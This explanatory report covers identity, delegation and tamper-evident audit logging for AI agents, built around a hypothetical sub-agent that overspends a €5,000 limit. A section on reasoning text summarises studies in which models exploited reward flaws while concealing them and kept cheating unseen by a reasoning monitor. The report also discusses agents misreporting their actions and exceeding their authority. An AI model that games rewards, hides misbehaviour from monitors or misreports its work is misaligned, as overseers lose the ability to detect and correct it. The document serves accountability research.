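Under RFC 8693, the ordering system must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when it decides whether to accept a request. Earlier actors, which are nested in the token, are "informational only". If the company had banned the purchasing agent on Wednesday, the ordering system could not refuse Thursday's order on the grounds that this agent was an earlier actor. To stop the order, the authorisation server would have to refuse the token exchange, or the company would have to cancel the sub-agent's access.

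This keeps access decisions simple, since the ordering system only has to recognise the program contacting it. Investigators can still read the earlier entries, which Jones and colleagues describe as a history trail. But a service that is not allowed to act on an entry has less reason to check it carefully or store it.

Nested entries in the trail also contain only details that identify the actor, so the sub-agent's token shows that the purchasing agent came before it but not what the purchasing agent was allowed to do. To compare their permissions, an investigator needs the earlier token or the server's log. The same agent can appear twice if it exchanges its token once to narrow the permissions and again to reach another service, so the number of entries may not match the number of parties.

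Most importantly, the authorisation server writes the chain. In the basic scheme, the purchasing agent does not sign anything to confirm that it handed the task to this sub-agent, so in a dispute the supplier would be relying on a record written by its opponent's server.

Two IETF drafts, both still proposals, try to fix this. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses RFC 8693's lack of common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain of actors across several token exchanges. It proposes six ways to do this, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses inconsistent labelling by giving separate fields to the registered application, the person or organisation that authorised the action, and the actor using that authorisation,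 so that a recipient does not have to infer one from another.

### Software, instance or task

The label "purchasing-agent-01" could refer to the software the company installed, the copy of it that started on Monday for a particular employee, or the task that copy was given. Standards have often failed to distinguish the software from the running copy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that participants at a recent IETF meeting in San Francisco discussed this ambiguity in OAuth's client identifiers.

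The company needs to record three identifiers to investigate the €7,200 order. The software's identity helps the company find and fix a fault that may affect every copy. The identity of the running copy, or instance, helps establish what happened on Thursday, because two copies of the same software can receive different instructions. A task identifier links the order to the €5,000 limit. If the purchasing agent crashed on Wednesday and a new copy took over, the task identifier would stay the same even though the instance had changed.

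Chan and colleagues propose identifying instances, which they define as roughly one chat session. An instance consists of the user who started the session and the context window, which is the text the model works from. Regenerating a response creates a new instance. They acknowledge that this definition ignores memory, which is a significant gap for an agent that carries information between sessions.

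Their ID combines a unique identifier with attributes, such as the developer's documentation, past incidents, or links to other instances. The sub-agent's ID could name the purchasing agent as its ancestor, which would help an investigator work back from the order. The supplier would have to check that nobody had altered the ID in transit, forged one in another party's name, or attached a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections, digital signatures and methods for binding an ID to an agent's output can address these threats, but the supplier still has to trust whoever wrote the ID.

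This proposal ties information to an instance but does not necessarily link that instance to the employee, because Chan and colleagues think including a user's identity may be appropriate only where the stakes are high. An ID also does not grant permission to spend anything. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments in which services continue to admit agents without IDs, so a missing ID would not prove that something was wrong.

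*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an ID could make it possible to restrict one misbehaving agent, much as an operating system can stop a single process. It also warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

Companies can already identify ordinary running programs, which engineers call workloads. The SPIFFE standard gives workloads short-lived identities backed by cryptographic evidence, so programs do not need to share a password. An IETF working group called WIMSE is developing ways for such identities to work across several systems. In the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz, an agent is a workload with the label `ai_agent`. The purchasing agent could present its workload identity as the actor token in an exchange, but that identity alone would show only which program is running, not who asked it to buy parts.

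### When the agent outlives the session

The employee may log off on Monday while the purchasing agent keeps working until Friday. The token above would cover the whole period, but if it is an ordinary bearer token, anyone who steals it can use it until it expires. Reece wants recipients to be able to check that an agent also controls a matching cryptographic key, which would make a stolen token useless on its own.

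The company could instead issue tokens that last an hour and give the agent a refresh token to get new ones without another login. Jones and colleagues say servers typically do not issue refresh tokens when exchanging one temporary credential for another, but may do so when a program needs access after the user has left. At each renewal, the company can check whether the employee still works there and whether the errand is still open. A renewal on Thursday would show that the server still accepted the permission, but the employee might not have reconsidered it.

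An agent's permissions can also change while it is running. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a procurement agent that manages stock for weeks while policies and approvals change. An investigator would need to know the limit that applied when the agent placed an order. A log that keeps only the current limit could make a permitted order look like a violation, or the reverse.

Reece proposes that the delegated authority should require fresh human approval for consequential actions. Agents further along the chain could tighten this requirement but not remove it. Each approval would apply to one exact action, and an agent could use it only once. If the company required approval for anything above €5,000, the approval would have to specify the €7,200, the parts and the supplier. A manager's general "go ahead" from Wednesday would not be enough, and the sub-agent could not reuse the approval for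 another order on Friday.

### Permission that the employee signs

In token exchange, the company's server vouches that the agent acts for the employee. South and colleagues would have the employee sign the permission directly. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth in which an identity provider confirms to other services who a user is, and it uses three tokens:

- The identity provider signs an ID token about the employee, as in an ordinary login.
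- An agent-ID token describes the agent and can include its identifier, capabilities and limitations.
- The employee signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, for example by including a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data change.

The delegation token should also specify when the permission ends or how to check whether it has been cancelled. It can include the agent's goal, limits on what the agent may do, and an address for audit logs. Before accepting an order, the supplier could verify the signature, confirm the identities of the employee and the agent, and read the €5,000 limit.

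This ties a particular employee to a particular agent and a stated permission. It is stronger evidence than a token from the company's server because an administrator could not produce it alone. That advantage depends on who controls the signing key. If company software keeps the key and signs automatically, the supplier must again trust the company's systems.

The signature proves that the employee set a limit of €5,000, but it does not cover individual orders, so the company needs other records to show what the agents then did. The delegation token also refers to a single agent, so the sub-agent would need its own token or further proof that the purchasing agent had passed on the permission.

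Stating the permission precisely is also difficult. The employee might type, "Buy the parts we need this week, but don't spend more than €5,000." South and colleagues suggest that a language model could turn such instructions into formal rules for the user to correct and approve. They would not rely on the plain-language version alone, because a model can misread it or an attacker can manipulate the agent. Formal rules work better for resources a system can list, such as accounts and folders, than for open-ended tasks.

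In the example, the model might write a limit of €5,000 per order instead of €5,000 in total. If the employee approved the rule without noticing, the permission would be wrong even though the signature was genuine. South and colleagues also warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users who see too many requests approve them without reading them.

### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) goes further and ties a permission to a specific purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. An early version, which PayPal describes on its developer blog, had Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates. In version 0.2, a Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate covers how it pays.

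Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains conditions that the user approves in advance, and a closed mandate authorises one finished transaction. Based on AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the employee's open Payment Mandate could contain these conditions:

```json
"constraints": [
  { "type": "payment.amount_range",
    "currency": "EUR", "max": 500000 },
  { "type": "payment.execution_date",
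    "not_after": "2026-12-11T16:00:00Z" },
  { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": [ { "id": "supplier-1", "name": "Parts Supplier" } ] }
]
```

The maximum is in cents, so 500000 means €5,000. The documentation defines the amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50. A developer who followed that example and entered 5000 to mean €5,000 would set a limit of €50.

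AP2 shows the conditions to the employee and obtains consent through a "trusted surface", an interface that must not rely on a language model. The open mandate also contains the purchasing agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use it. After the agent chooses the parts, the supplier signs a checkout containing the purchase details. The agent then signs closed mandates that include a hash of that checkout.

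For the €7,200 order, the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, would compare the amount with the open Payment Mandate and return a signed error instead of a payment token. The supplier could not catch the problem from the Checkout Mandate it receives, because AP2's conditions for that mandate cover merchants and items but not the total price. If the company normally bought parts on account and paid the invoice later, outside AP2, the order could reach the supplier without the credential provider's check.

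AP2 has a separate budget condition for mandates that an agent uses repeatedly. It requires the verifier to add up earlier payments, so the verifier could catch smaller orders that together exceed the limit.

After a purchase, the mandates and signed receipts can serve as evidence. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, whoever examines a dispute recomputes the checkout's hash and confirms that the receipts match the mandates. This links the conditions, the agent's key, the supplier's offer and the payment, which is much more than a general delegation token links.

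The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents, which is what happened when the purchasing agent handed the supplier contact to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent signed with the purchasing agent's key, no one could tell from the mandate which of them had acted. AP2 also does not specify how the agent turns the employee's request into conditions, how long anyone must keep the evidence, or how a dispute should end.

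AP2 also allows a trusted agent provider, the company that supplies the agent, to sign with its own key on the employee's behalf. The mandate then proves that the provider vouched for the employee's consent. If the provider recorded that consent wrongly, checking the signature would not reveal the mistake.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, was developing a way for merchants, card issuers and networks to see what a consumer had authorised an agent to do. They do not routinely exchange that information today.

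### When the supplier has to check the chain

Within the company, every system can trust the same authorisation server. The supplier has to decide whether to trust a server that another business runs, and RFC 8693 does not specify how to decide. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. The company and supplier could agree on rules in their contract or join a marketplace that has them. A sub-agent that approaches an unfamiliar supplier on the open internet has no such arrangement.

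According to Reece, the supplier must obtain the cryptographic keys needed to check the company's tokens, and it must know that those keys belong to the company. Shared infrastructure can supply the keys, but confirming whose they are requires some initial act that links a key to a real business, and no technical method removes that step. After that, the company can use its existing keys to vouch for new ones, so it and the supplier do not have to repeat the step for each order.

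Cancelled permissions are harder to handle across this boundary. The supplier could contact the company's server before accepting each order, but that would cause delays, make the supplier dependent on the server, and show the company when its agent used its authority. Reece would instead let the supplier check a stored list of cancellations and reject orders when the list is too old. Suppose the supplier updates its list at 09:00, the employee cancels the errand at 10:00, and the order arrives at 10:15. The supplier might accept it in good faith, and the records would correctly link the order to a permission the employee had already cancelled.

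No widely deployed system meets all of Reece's requirements, which include proof that no agent passed on more authority than it had and that nobody changed the recorded identity of the person at the start of the chain. *AI Identity* similarly concluded in April 2026 that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of agents trace the authority back to a person.

The supplier may not need the employee's name. Flanagan argues that a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it, and worries that identifiers for agents could let different services link one person's activities. The company could put a code in the token instead of an email address and reveal the employee's identity only if a dispute required it.

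In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) describe a system they have built for agents from different organisations. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which issues certificates to its agents, and partners exchange public keys without needing a common authority. An agent signs each request with its private key. Its credentials can also list the model, tools and system prompt that its organisation approved, and the recipient can compare these with a signed report of what the agent is running. The report comes from the computer that hosts the agent, so a compromised host could falsify it.

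They tested the design in a simulation with 14 types of attack and five language models, all well behind today's leading systems. For the 11 types tested in every configuration, the share of attacks stopped rose from 40% to 80%. Five language models judged the results, and four of them were among the models being tested.

Identity checks can help show where a request came from, but they may do little to stop an attack by a genuine agent. In one attack, an agent at one organisation asked another organisation's agent to record a student as having graduated. The requesting agent was genuine, so checking its identity, certificate and configuration made little difference. Between 13% and 19% of attempts failed with or without these checks. When the researchers added a permission rule that outside requests could not change an organisation's records, 71% failed.

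The checks added about 174 microseconds per request, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. That figure comes from a single-process simulation without network delays and excludes the work of issuing certificates, registering agents and cancelling access.

ATI's certificates identify the agent, its organisation and its role, but not the person who authorised the task. Nguyen and Husain left out delegation tokens because a single monitor in their simulation could see every step, and they say a real deployment would need them. Their log also does not yet record who delegated to whom. With ATI as tested, the supplier could establish that one of the company's agents had sent the €7,200 order, but not that an employee had authorised an errand or set a €5,000 limit.

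## Recording the action and the decision behind it

Credentials can identify the agent that sent the €7,200 order, but to find out how the order came to exceed the limit, the company needs an account of the whole errand from Monday onwards. The employee's request may already be in a chat tool, the tokens in the authorisation server's log, and the order in the ordering system, but these records are of limited use if nobody can tell that they belong together. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a common set of records linked by shared identifiers.

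### Four records for one order

Their draft has four types of record:

- **Interaction records** cover what passes between people and agents, such as instructions, responses, approvals and refusals. They also cover conversations between agents.
- **Authorisation transition records** cover each change in what an agent may do, from the first grant to its expiry or cancellation.
- **Delegation records** cover who passed authority to whom, and on what conditions.
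- **Action records** cover what happened in another system, at the point where the action took effect.

Short versions for the €7,200 order could look like this:

```json
[
  { "event_id": "int-001", "trace_id": "errand-311",
    "timestamp": "2026-12-07T09:00:00Z", "type": "interaction",
    "actor": "employee@company.example",
    "content": "Buy the parts we need this week, but don't spend more than €5,000." },

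  { "event_id": "auth-001", "trace_id": "errand-311", "parent_id": "int-001",
    "timestamp": "2026-12-07T09:01:00Z", "type": "authorization_transition",
    "actor": "employee@company.example", "trigger": "user_approval",
    "previous_state": { "scope": [] },
    "new_state": { "scope": ["order:max-eur-5000"],
                   "expires_at": "2026-12-11T16:00:00Z" } },

  { "event_id": "del-001", "trace_id": "errand-311", "parent_id": "auth-001",
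    "timestamp": "2026-12-10T10:00:00Z", "type": "delegation",
    "delegator": "purchasing-agent-01", "delegatee": "supplier-subagent-07",
    "scope": ["order:max-eur-5000"],
    "constraints": { "expires_at": "2026-12-10T17:00:00Z" } },

  { "event_id": "act-001", "trace_id": "errand-311", "parent_id": "del-001",
    "timestamp": "2026-12-10T14:20:00Z", "type": "action",
    "actor": "supplier-subagent-07", "on_behalf_of": "employee@company.example",
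    "action": { "target": "orders.company.example",
                "operation": "create_order", "amount_eur": 7200 },
    "authorization": { "scope": ["order:max-eur-5000"] } }
]
```

All four records have the same `trace_id`, so a search for "errand-311" finds them all. The `parent_id` identifies the preceding event, so an investigator who starts from the order, act-001, can go back to the handover to the sub-agent, then to the employee's grant, and finally to the original request.

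The field names follow the draft's samples, which Kühlewind and Birkholz describe as placeholders, but `content` and `amount_eur` are additions. The draft's sample action record names the target system and the operation but gives no details of the request. A record in that form would show that the sub-agent had created an order, but not that the order was for €7,200.

The authorisation transition records, read in order, show which permission was in force at any moment. If a manager had raised the limit on Wednesday, a second record would list €5,000 as the previous state and €7,200 as the new one. If the log is complete and contains no such record, the limit on Thursday was still €5,000.

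The links also depend on every system passing the identifiers on. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest putting them in the headers of web requests or in the access token, and no central component matches the records afterwards. If the sub-agent starts a new `trace_id` when it places the order, or a system along the way drops the header, the order stays in the log but is no longer linked to the errand. Trace Context, an existing web standard for following a request through several systems, could carry the identifiers but would need extensions for identity, delegation and permissions.

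### Who should write the record

Suppose the sub-agent reports to the purchasing agent that it has ordered the parts within budget. If the company keeps only that message, it may not learn about the €7,200 until the invoice arrives. A model can misdescribe what it did, and an attacker who controls an agent can make it send false reports. An agent may also lack the information to report correctly. If the connection fails just after the ordering system accepts an order, the sub-agent might log a failure, try again and buy the parts twice.

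Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want the service that receives a request to record it as it arrived, "not as reported by the Agent". Their draft names this record inconsistently. In the overview, agents write action records and services write separate service records, but later sections place action records at the boundary where the action took effect. For the order, the useful record is the ordering system's, because it shows what that system accepted.

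The agents' own records are still worth keeping. The ordering system records only the requests it receives, so its records cannot show that the sub-agent first asked three other suppliers, or what the purchasing agent told the sub-agent to buy. If an agent's records and a service's records disagree, the company also learns that something went wrong between the two. To make such comparisons possible, the format should distinguish the system that wrote a record from the agent the record is about, as the draft proposes.

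The supplier's system also records the order. In a dispute, the supplier and the company have opposite interests, so if both logs show €7,200, neither side can easily deny the amount. If the supplier's log shows €7,200 and the company's shows €4,700, investigators know that at least one log is wrong, although they may need signed receipts to establish which.

A company can also put a recorder between its agents and everything they use. Nian and colleagues report tests of their own group's system, Aegis, which intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and in each case stores the tool's name, the full arguments, any output, the time and the decision. A blocked order would therefore leave a record even though the ordering system never received it.

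Across 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Speed is therefore a weak argument against this kind of recording. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But it records only the program that made the call and its session, not the full chain of delegation, so it would identify the sub-agent but might miss the employee.

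Kühlewind and Birkholz also describe a simpler arrangement in which each agent has its own store of records and sends copies to the store of the agent it is dealing with. This avoids a separate channel, but each store belongs to the same party as the agent it covers. They acknowledge that their architecture does not help when a service refuses to record what it received, or when all the operators collude. The architecture is also meant for investigations after the event, so good records alone would not have stopped the order.

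### Why a missing field matters more than missing events

Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable when every relevant record lacks a field the rule requires, however many events the log contains.

The proof is short. If F is again the set of required fields, and R is all the fields that investigators can recover from the relevant records, a finding of "comply" or "violate" requires every member of F to be in R:

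F ⊆ R

Checking the rule that a manager must approve orders above €5,000 in advance requires a record of the amount, the time of the order, the approver and the time of the approval. If any one of these fields is missing, the record is not enough to check the rule. If no record names the approver, later analysis can identify them only if there is some trace elsewhere.

A separate approval system can supply the missing approver field, as long as an investigator can connect the approval to the order. But every field must be available for each order. If the log names the approver of Monday's order but leaves Thursday's blank, the company cannot tell whether anyone approved the €7,200.

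The result is also slightly too strict for some rules. An order for €4,000 complies with the approval rule whether or not the log has an approver field, because the rule applies only above €5,000. The proposition assumes that every case requires the same fields. It works best as a design check. Before the agents start, the company can list the rules it may later need to enforce, work out which fields each one requires, and check whether the log's format includes them.

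### Measuring how complete a record is

Nian and colleagues also define measures of how much of a run the record covers. Suppose the sub-agent took 12 relevant actions on Thursday. The log contains 11 of them and is missing an earlier order attempt, which the ordering system refused. For 9 of the 12, the log has the full delegation chain, from the sub-agent through the purchasing agent and the employee to the company. For the other two recorded actions, it shows only the sub-agent.

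Calculating the remaining measures requires some further assumptions. Each action needs five fields: time, agent, operation, amount and outcome. Eight of the recorded actions have all five, and three have only the time, agent and operation. The refused attempt was one of the day's five phases. The company wants to check three rules, but it can't check one of them without the approver field, which is missing.

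| Measure | What it covers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Relevant actions that appear in the log at all | 11 / 12 | 92% |
| Record fidelity | Required fields present in the recorded actions, on average | (8 × 1 + 3 × 3/5) / 11 | 89% |
| Attribution completeness | Relevant actions with a full delegation chain | 9 / 12 | 75% |
| Attribution chain depth | Links recovered per relevant action, on average | (9 × 4 + 2 × 1 + 0) / 12 | 3.2 of 4 |
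| Lifecycle phase coverage | Phases that the log shows | 4 / 5 | 80% |
| Gap burden | Steps in the phases that the log does not show | 1 | 1 step |
| Structural policy decidability rate | Rules that the log can decide | 2 / 3 | 67% |

Attribution completeness is 9/12 rather than 9/11 because the denominator includes every relevant action, even those missing from the log. A company therefore can't improve its score by deleting awkward entries. If it deleted the two records with broken chains, all nine remaining records would have a full chain, but attribution completeness would stay at 75% and action coverage would fall from 92% to 75%.

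A log has to reach a set threshold on each measure in this table except attribution chain depth, which Nian and colleagues use only for diagnosis. A high score on one measure therefore cannot make up for a low score on another.

The averages treat all actions alike, which is a serious weakness. Action coverage would be 92% whether the missing action was a look at the catalogue or the €7,200 order. A company could require complete records for orders and payments, and accept gaps for less important actions.

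The company also has to know that there were 12 actions. The agent's log lists only 11, so the score would look like 100%. In a test, engineers can count the actions independently. In normal use, the company needs a second source, such as the ordering system's record of refused requests. Nian and colleagues note a similar problem with the measure for phases. If the log shows no approval phase, either nobody approved the order or nobody recorded the approval. Explicit entries for the start and end of each phase could help the company tell which happened.

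### What counts as the decision

When a manager signs an order, the signature is a reasonable stand-in for the decision. With an agent, a model produces a tool call from the text in front of it, and other software determines whether the call goes through. The company can record most of what surrounds that step:

| Part of the decision | What to store | What it could reveal about the order |
|---|---|---|
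| Instructions | The employee's request, the company's standing instructions and the purchasing agent's message to the sub-agent | Whether the €5,000 limit reached the sub-agent |
| Inputs | The catalogue entries, quotes and supplier messages that the sub-agent received | Whether the price rose, or a supplier's message told the agent to buy more |
| Policy check | The rule and its version, the values compared and the result | Whether any system tested the order against the limit |
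| Human approval | The approver, the time and what the approval screen showed | Whether a manager approved €7,200 or just "the parts order" |
| Model version | The model, its settings, its tools and the version of the agent software | Whether somebody changed the agent shortly before the order |

The purchasing agent's message to the sub-agent is easy to overlook because no person took part in the exchange. If the message said "order the parts on this list" and left out the limit, the fault lies in the handover. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat dialogue between agents as conversation, so they count such messages as interaction records.

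They also want a record when an agent should have asked for approval and did not. The agent cannot be relied on to write it, since it may not have noticed that the rule applied. A separate policy check can compare the €7,200 with the limit and record that the order needed approval but had none.

With the inputs and the model version, the company can rerun the situation. A model may respond differently to identical text, so the reruns can show what the agent tends to do but do not replay Thursday's events. Suppose the sub-agent exceeds €5,000 in 40 of 100 runs with the original message, and in none of 100 runs when the message includes the limit. The company would then have good evidence that omitting the limit mattered. It could not run this test if it had stored only the order, or if the model was no longer available.

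### How much weight a model's stated reasoning deserves

Many models generate reasoning text before they act, and Kühlewind and Birkholz would include it in interaction records "where exposed by the model". Suppose the sub-agent's text says that the supplier sells only full pallets, that the cheapest costs €7,200, and that the employee needs the parts this week. This looks like the reason for the order. The log can prove that the model generated the text, but not that the text reflects what drove the order.

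In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's stated reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

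Researchers trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that let a wrong answer earn a reward. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time. In five of the six tasks, they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models, without hints, whether one thing was larger than another, and then asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such rationalisation was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

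Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did poorly on one test and very well on the other. The first measures whether a model leaves out an influence on its answer, and the second whether it constructs an argument for an answer it reached in some other way. Neither test shows how often reasoning text is reliable in general, and all these models are well behind today's. But the results show that a fluent and sensible explanation can omit the factor that changed the output.

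Reasoning text can still be very useful to an investigator. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor detected cheating on coding tasks much better when it read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. After enough training to avoid suspicious reasoning, however, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning. The text's usefulness therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model, and the company usually cannot check that.

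If the sub-agent mentions the €5,000 limit in its text and then proposes to spend €7,200, the company has strong evidence that the limit reached the sub-agent, and can confirm this from the stored instructions. If the text does not mention the limit, the company cannot conclude that the sub-agent never received it. A statement that the order was "within the authorised budget" is not evidence of compliance, which the company can determine by comparing the order's amount with the permission.

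The company can test the explanation about pallets by checking whether the supplier's message contained that condition, then removing the condition and running the task again. If the sub-agent still spends €7,200, the pallets were probably not the reason. The company should therefore store the reasoning text where it can, label it as the model's output, and base its findings on other records.

### The IETF's work on agent auditing

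There is no agreed standard yet for the format of these records. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a "Birds of a Feather" session at the IETF, a meeting to discuss whether a new topic deserves a working group. The request proposed forming a group to develop an architecture, common models for audit records, and ways to pass the identifiers between systems.

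Thomas Fossati objected almost at once. In the IETF mailing-list discussion *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), he wrote that the proposal seemed to overlap considerably with existing groups, including WIMSE and OAuth. The request gives this view some support, since it lists existing protocols for delegation, workload identity, attestation and transparency, and names only the data model for records as entirely new. The case for a separate group is that an investigator needs all of these to work together, and Kühlewind argues that existing mechanisms each capture only part of what happened.

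On 6 July, the status of Kühlewind's request changed to "Declined", with no reason in the document's history. AUDIT still got a session at the IETF meeting in San Francisco, which ran from 14 to 20 November. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions. It set aside 15 minutes for use cases, including cloud provisioning in companies, and 30 minutes for open discussion of the scope and the draft charter, followed by questions to the room.

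Flanagan, who wrote about the meeting on 1 December, mentions the session but reports no decision on a working group. Such a session cannot create one by itself, because the IETF's steering group has to approve a charter. The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz is still an individual draft with no formal standing in the IETF. It expires on 11 March 2027 unless they renew it. A company can already use the four record types internally, but to match its records with the supplier's, it would have to agree with the supplier on which identifiers to use.

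## Protecting the record from alteration and overexposure

Even if the company has a complete account of the errand, the supplier has only the company's word that nobody has changed it. An administrator could try to hide the overspend by changing €7,200 to €4,900 in the database. Whether anyone could detect the edit depends on how the company stores its log and what outsiders hold to compare it with.

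Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a log on four levels:

| Level | Protection | What happens to the administrator's edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | An ordinary file or database table | It leaves no trace |
| 1, append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder old entries | The storage system may block it, but if the administrator gets round the block, nothing in the entry reveals the change |
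| 2, hash-chained | A calculation links each entry to the one before | A check fails, unless the administrator recalculates the later links |
| 3, signed | Someone signs entries or batches with a private key | A check fails, unless the administrator can use the key |

The order of the levels can mislead. Append-only storage is meant to prevent changes, while hashes and signatures only reveal them. A level 1 log stored by another firm may be better evidence than a level 3 log whose key the administrator controls. Protection also has to start early, because a signature first added on Friday cannot show that Thursday's entries were still in their original state.

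### How a hash chain exposes an edit

The calculation uses hashes, the short fingerprints that also tie a delegation token to the tokens it refers to. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns data of any length into 32 bytes. The method works only if it is infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash.

The recorder has to write each entry in one exact format before hashing it. Otherwise "7200" and "7200.0" would give different hashes for the same order, and a harmless software change could look like tampering. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a fixed binary encoding for this reason.

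In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers both its own record and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The first entry uses an agreed starting value as its previous hash. The table shows a log of five entries after the administrator's edit, with invented hashes of four characters in place of real ones:

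| Entry | Record | Stored hash | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee's request | 3fa2 | 3fa2 |
| 2 | Permission to spend up to €5,000 | 91c7 | 91c7 |
| 3 | Handover to the sub-agent | 5d08 | 5d08 |
| 4 | Order for €7,200, changed to €4,900 | b64e | 20f9 |
| 5 | End of the sub-agent's task | e713 | 8ac1 |

An auditor recalculates the hashes in order, and the first three match. For entry 4, the auditor hashes 5d08 together with the edited order and gets 20f9 instead of b64e, so verification fails there.

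The administrator could replace b64e with 20f9. Entry 4 would then pass, but verification would fail at entry 5, because entry 5's hash also depends on entry 4's. If the administrator also replaced entry 5's hash, e713, with 8ac1, the whole chain would verify again, and the edit would be detectable only if someone else had kept a copy of e713.

Deleting the end of the log takes even less work. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, points out that any opening section of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If the administrator deletes entries 4 and 5 from a five-entry log, the first three still pass verification. To detect the deletion, the auditor needs the latest hash and the number of entries from a source the administrator does not control.

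Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits, deletions and swaps at ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 entries. A hash chain alone exposed every swap and 90% of the edits and deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because, in their design, the hash that would reveal a change is stored in the next entry. Summarising the entries in batches exposed those changes too. The test did not cover an administrator who rebuilds the log along with its hashes and summaries, which no check confined to the administrator's own copy could detect.

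### What a signature adds

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, and anyone can use the public key to check a signature. If the ordering system signs the entry for €7,200, the administrator can still change the amount but cannot produce a matching signature without the private key.

A signature on one entry does not reveal that another entry is missing, so systems often combine signatures with a chain. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that intercepts tool calls, signs each entry using a separate key for each agent, and chains the entries. Nian and colleagues place the system on level 3.

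That rating does not reflect who can use the keys. An administrator with access to them could rebuild the chain and sign it again. A thief who stole the ordering system's key on Wednesday could sign a false order on Thursday, and the signature would look genuine.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want agents that sign records to use a key tied to their workload identity, never a long-lived shared one. They also want a separate auditing service to sign records with its own key. These measures limit what a thief can do with one stolen key, but they do not reveal the theft. After the company discovers a theft, it can rely on earlier signatures only if independent evidence shows that they existed before the theft. The date inside a signed record is not enough, because the thief can write any date.

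### Finding one entry among a million

The supplier may want to verify only its own order, and the company will not want to hand over the rest of its log. A Merkle tree lets the supplier verify its order without seeing the other entries. The company hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash remains. This hash, called the root, depends on every entry.

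Suppose the log has 1,048,576 entries, which is 2 to the power of 20. The supplier already has a root it trusts and wants to check that the order is in the log:

1. The supplier hashes the entry for the order.
2. The company provides the hash of the neighbouring entry. The supplier joins the two hashes in the right order and hashes the result, which now covers two entries.
3. The company provides the hash of the neighbouring pair, and the supplier calculates a hash that covers four entries.
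4. After 20 such steps, the supplier has a hash that covers all 1,048,576 entries and compares it with the root.

The company has to provide the entry, its position and 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, which add up to 640 bytes. The supplier does not see the contents of any other entry. With a simple chain, the supplier would have to work through every later entry to reach the latest hash. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to a Merkle proof. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) measured proofs of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

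The proof shows that the order is in the log, but not that it is the only order there. The company could keep two versions of the log and give the supplier one root and its auditor another. A consistency proof, which shows that an older log is the unchanged beginning of a newer one, can expose this if the supplier and the auditor compare roots.

Zhang's system, PunkGo, records agents' actions in a Merkle tree on the user's computer. It protects the log from the agents, but someone with full control of the computer could stop the program, change the stored data and rebuild the tree. The administrator in the example may well have that control.

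### Receipts from outside the company

A transparency log is a register that accepts new entries, issues a receipt for each and never changes old ones. Browsers' certificate system already uses this method to make the issuing of website certificates public. For agents, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the auditing service sign important records and enter them in such a log before they leave the company's systems, or as soon as the network allows.

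If the order entry has a receipt from 14:21 on Thursday, the administrator can no longer replace it unnoticed. Receipts would also make backdating detectable. If somebody wrote a manager's approval on Friday and dated it Wednesday, its receipt would still be dated Friday. To show that a genuine Wednesday approval existed on Wednesday, the company would have to obtain its receipt that day.

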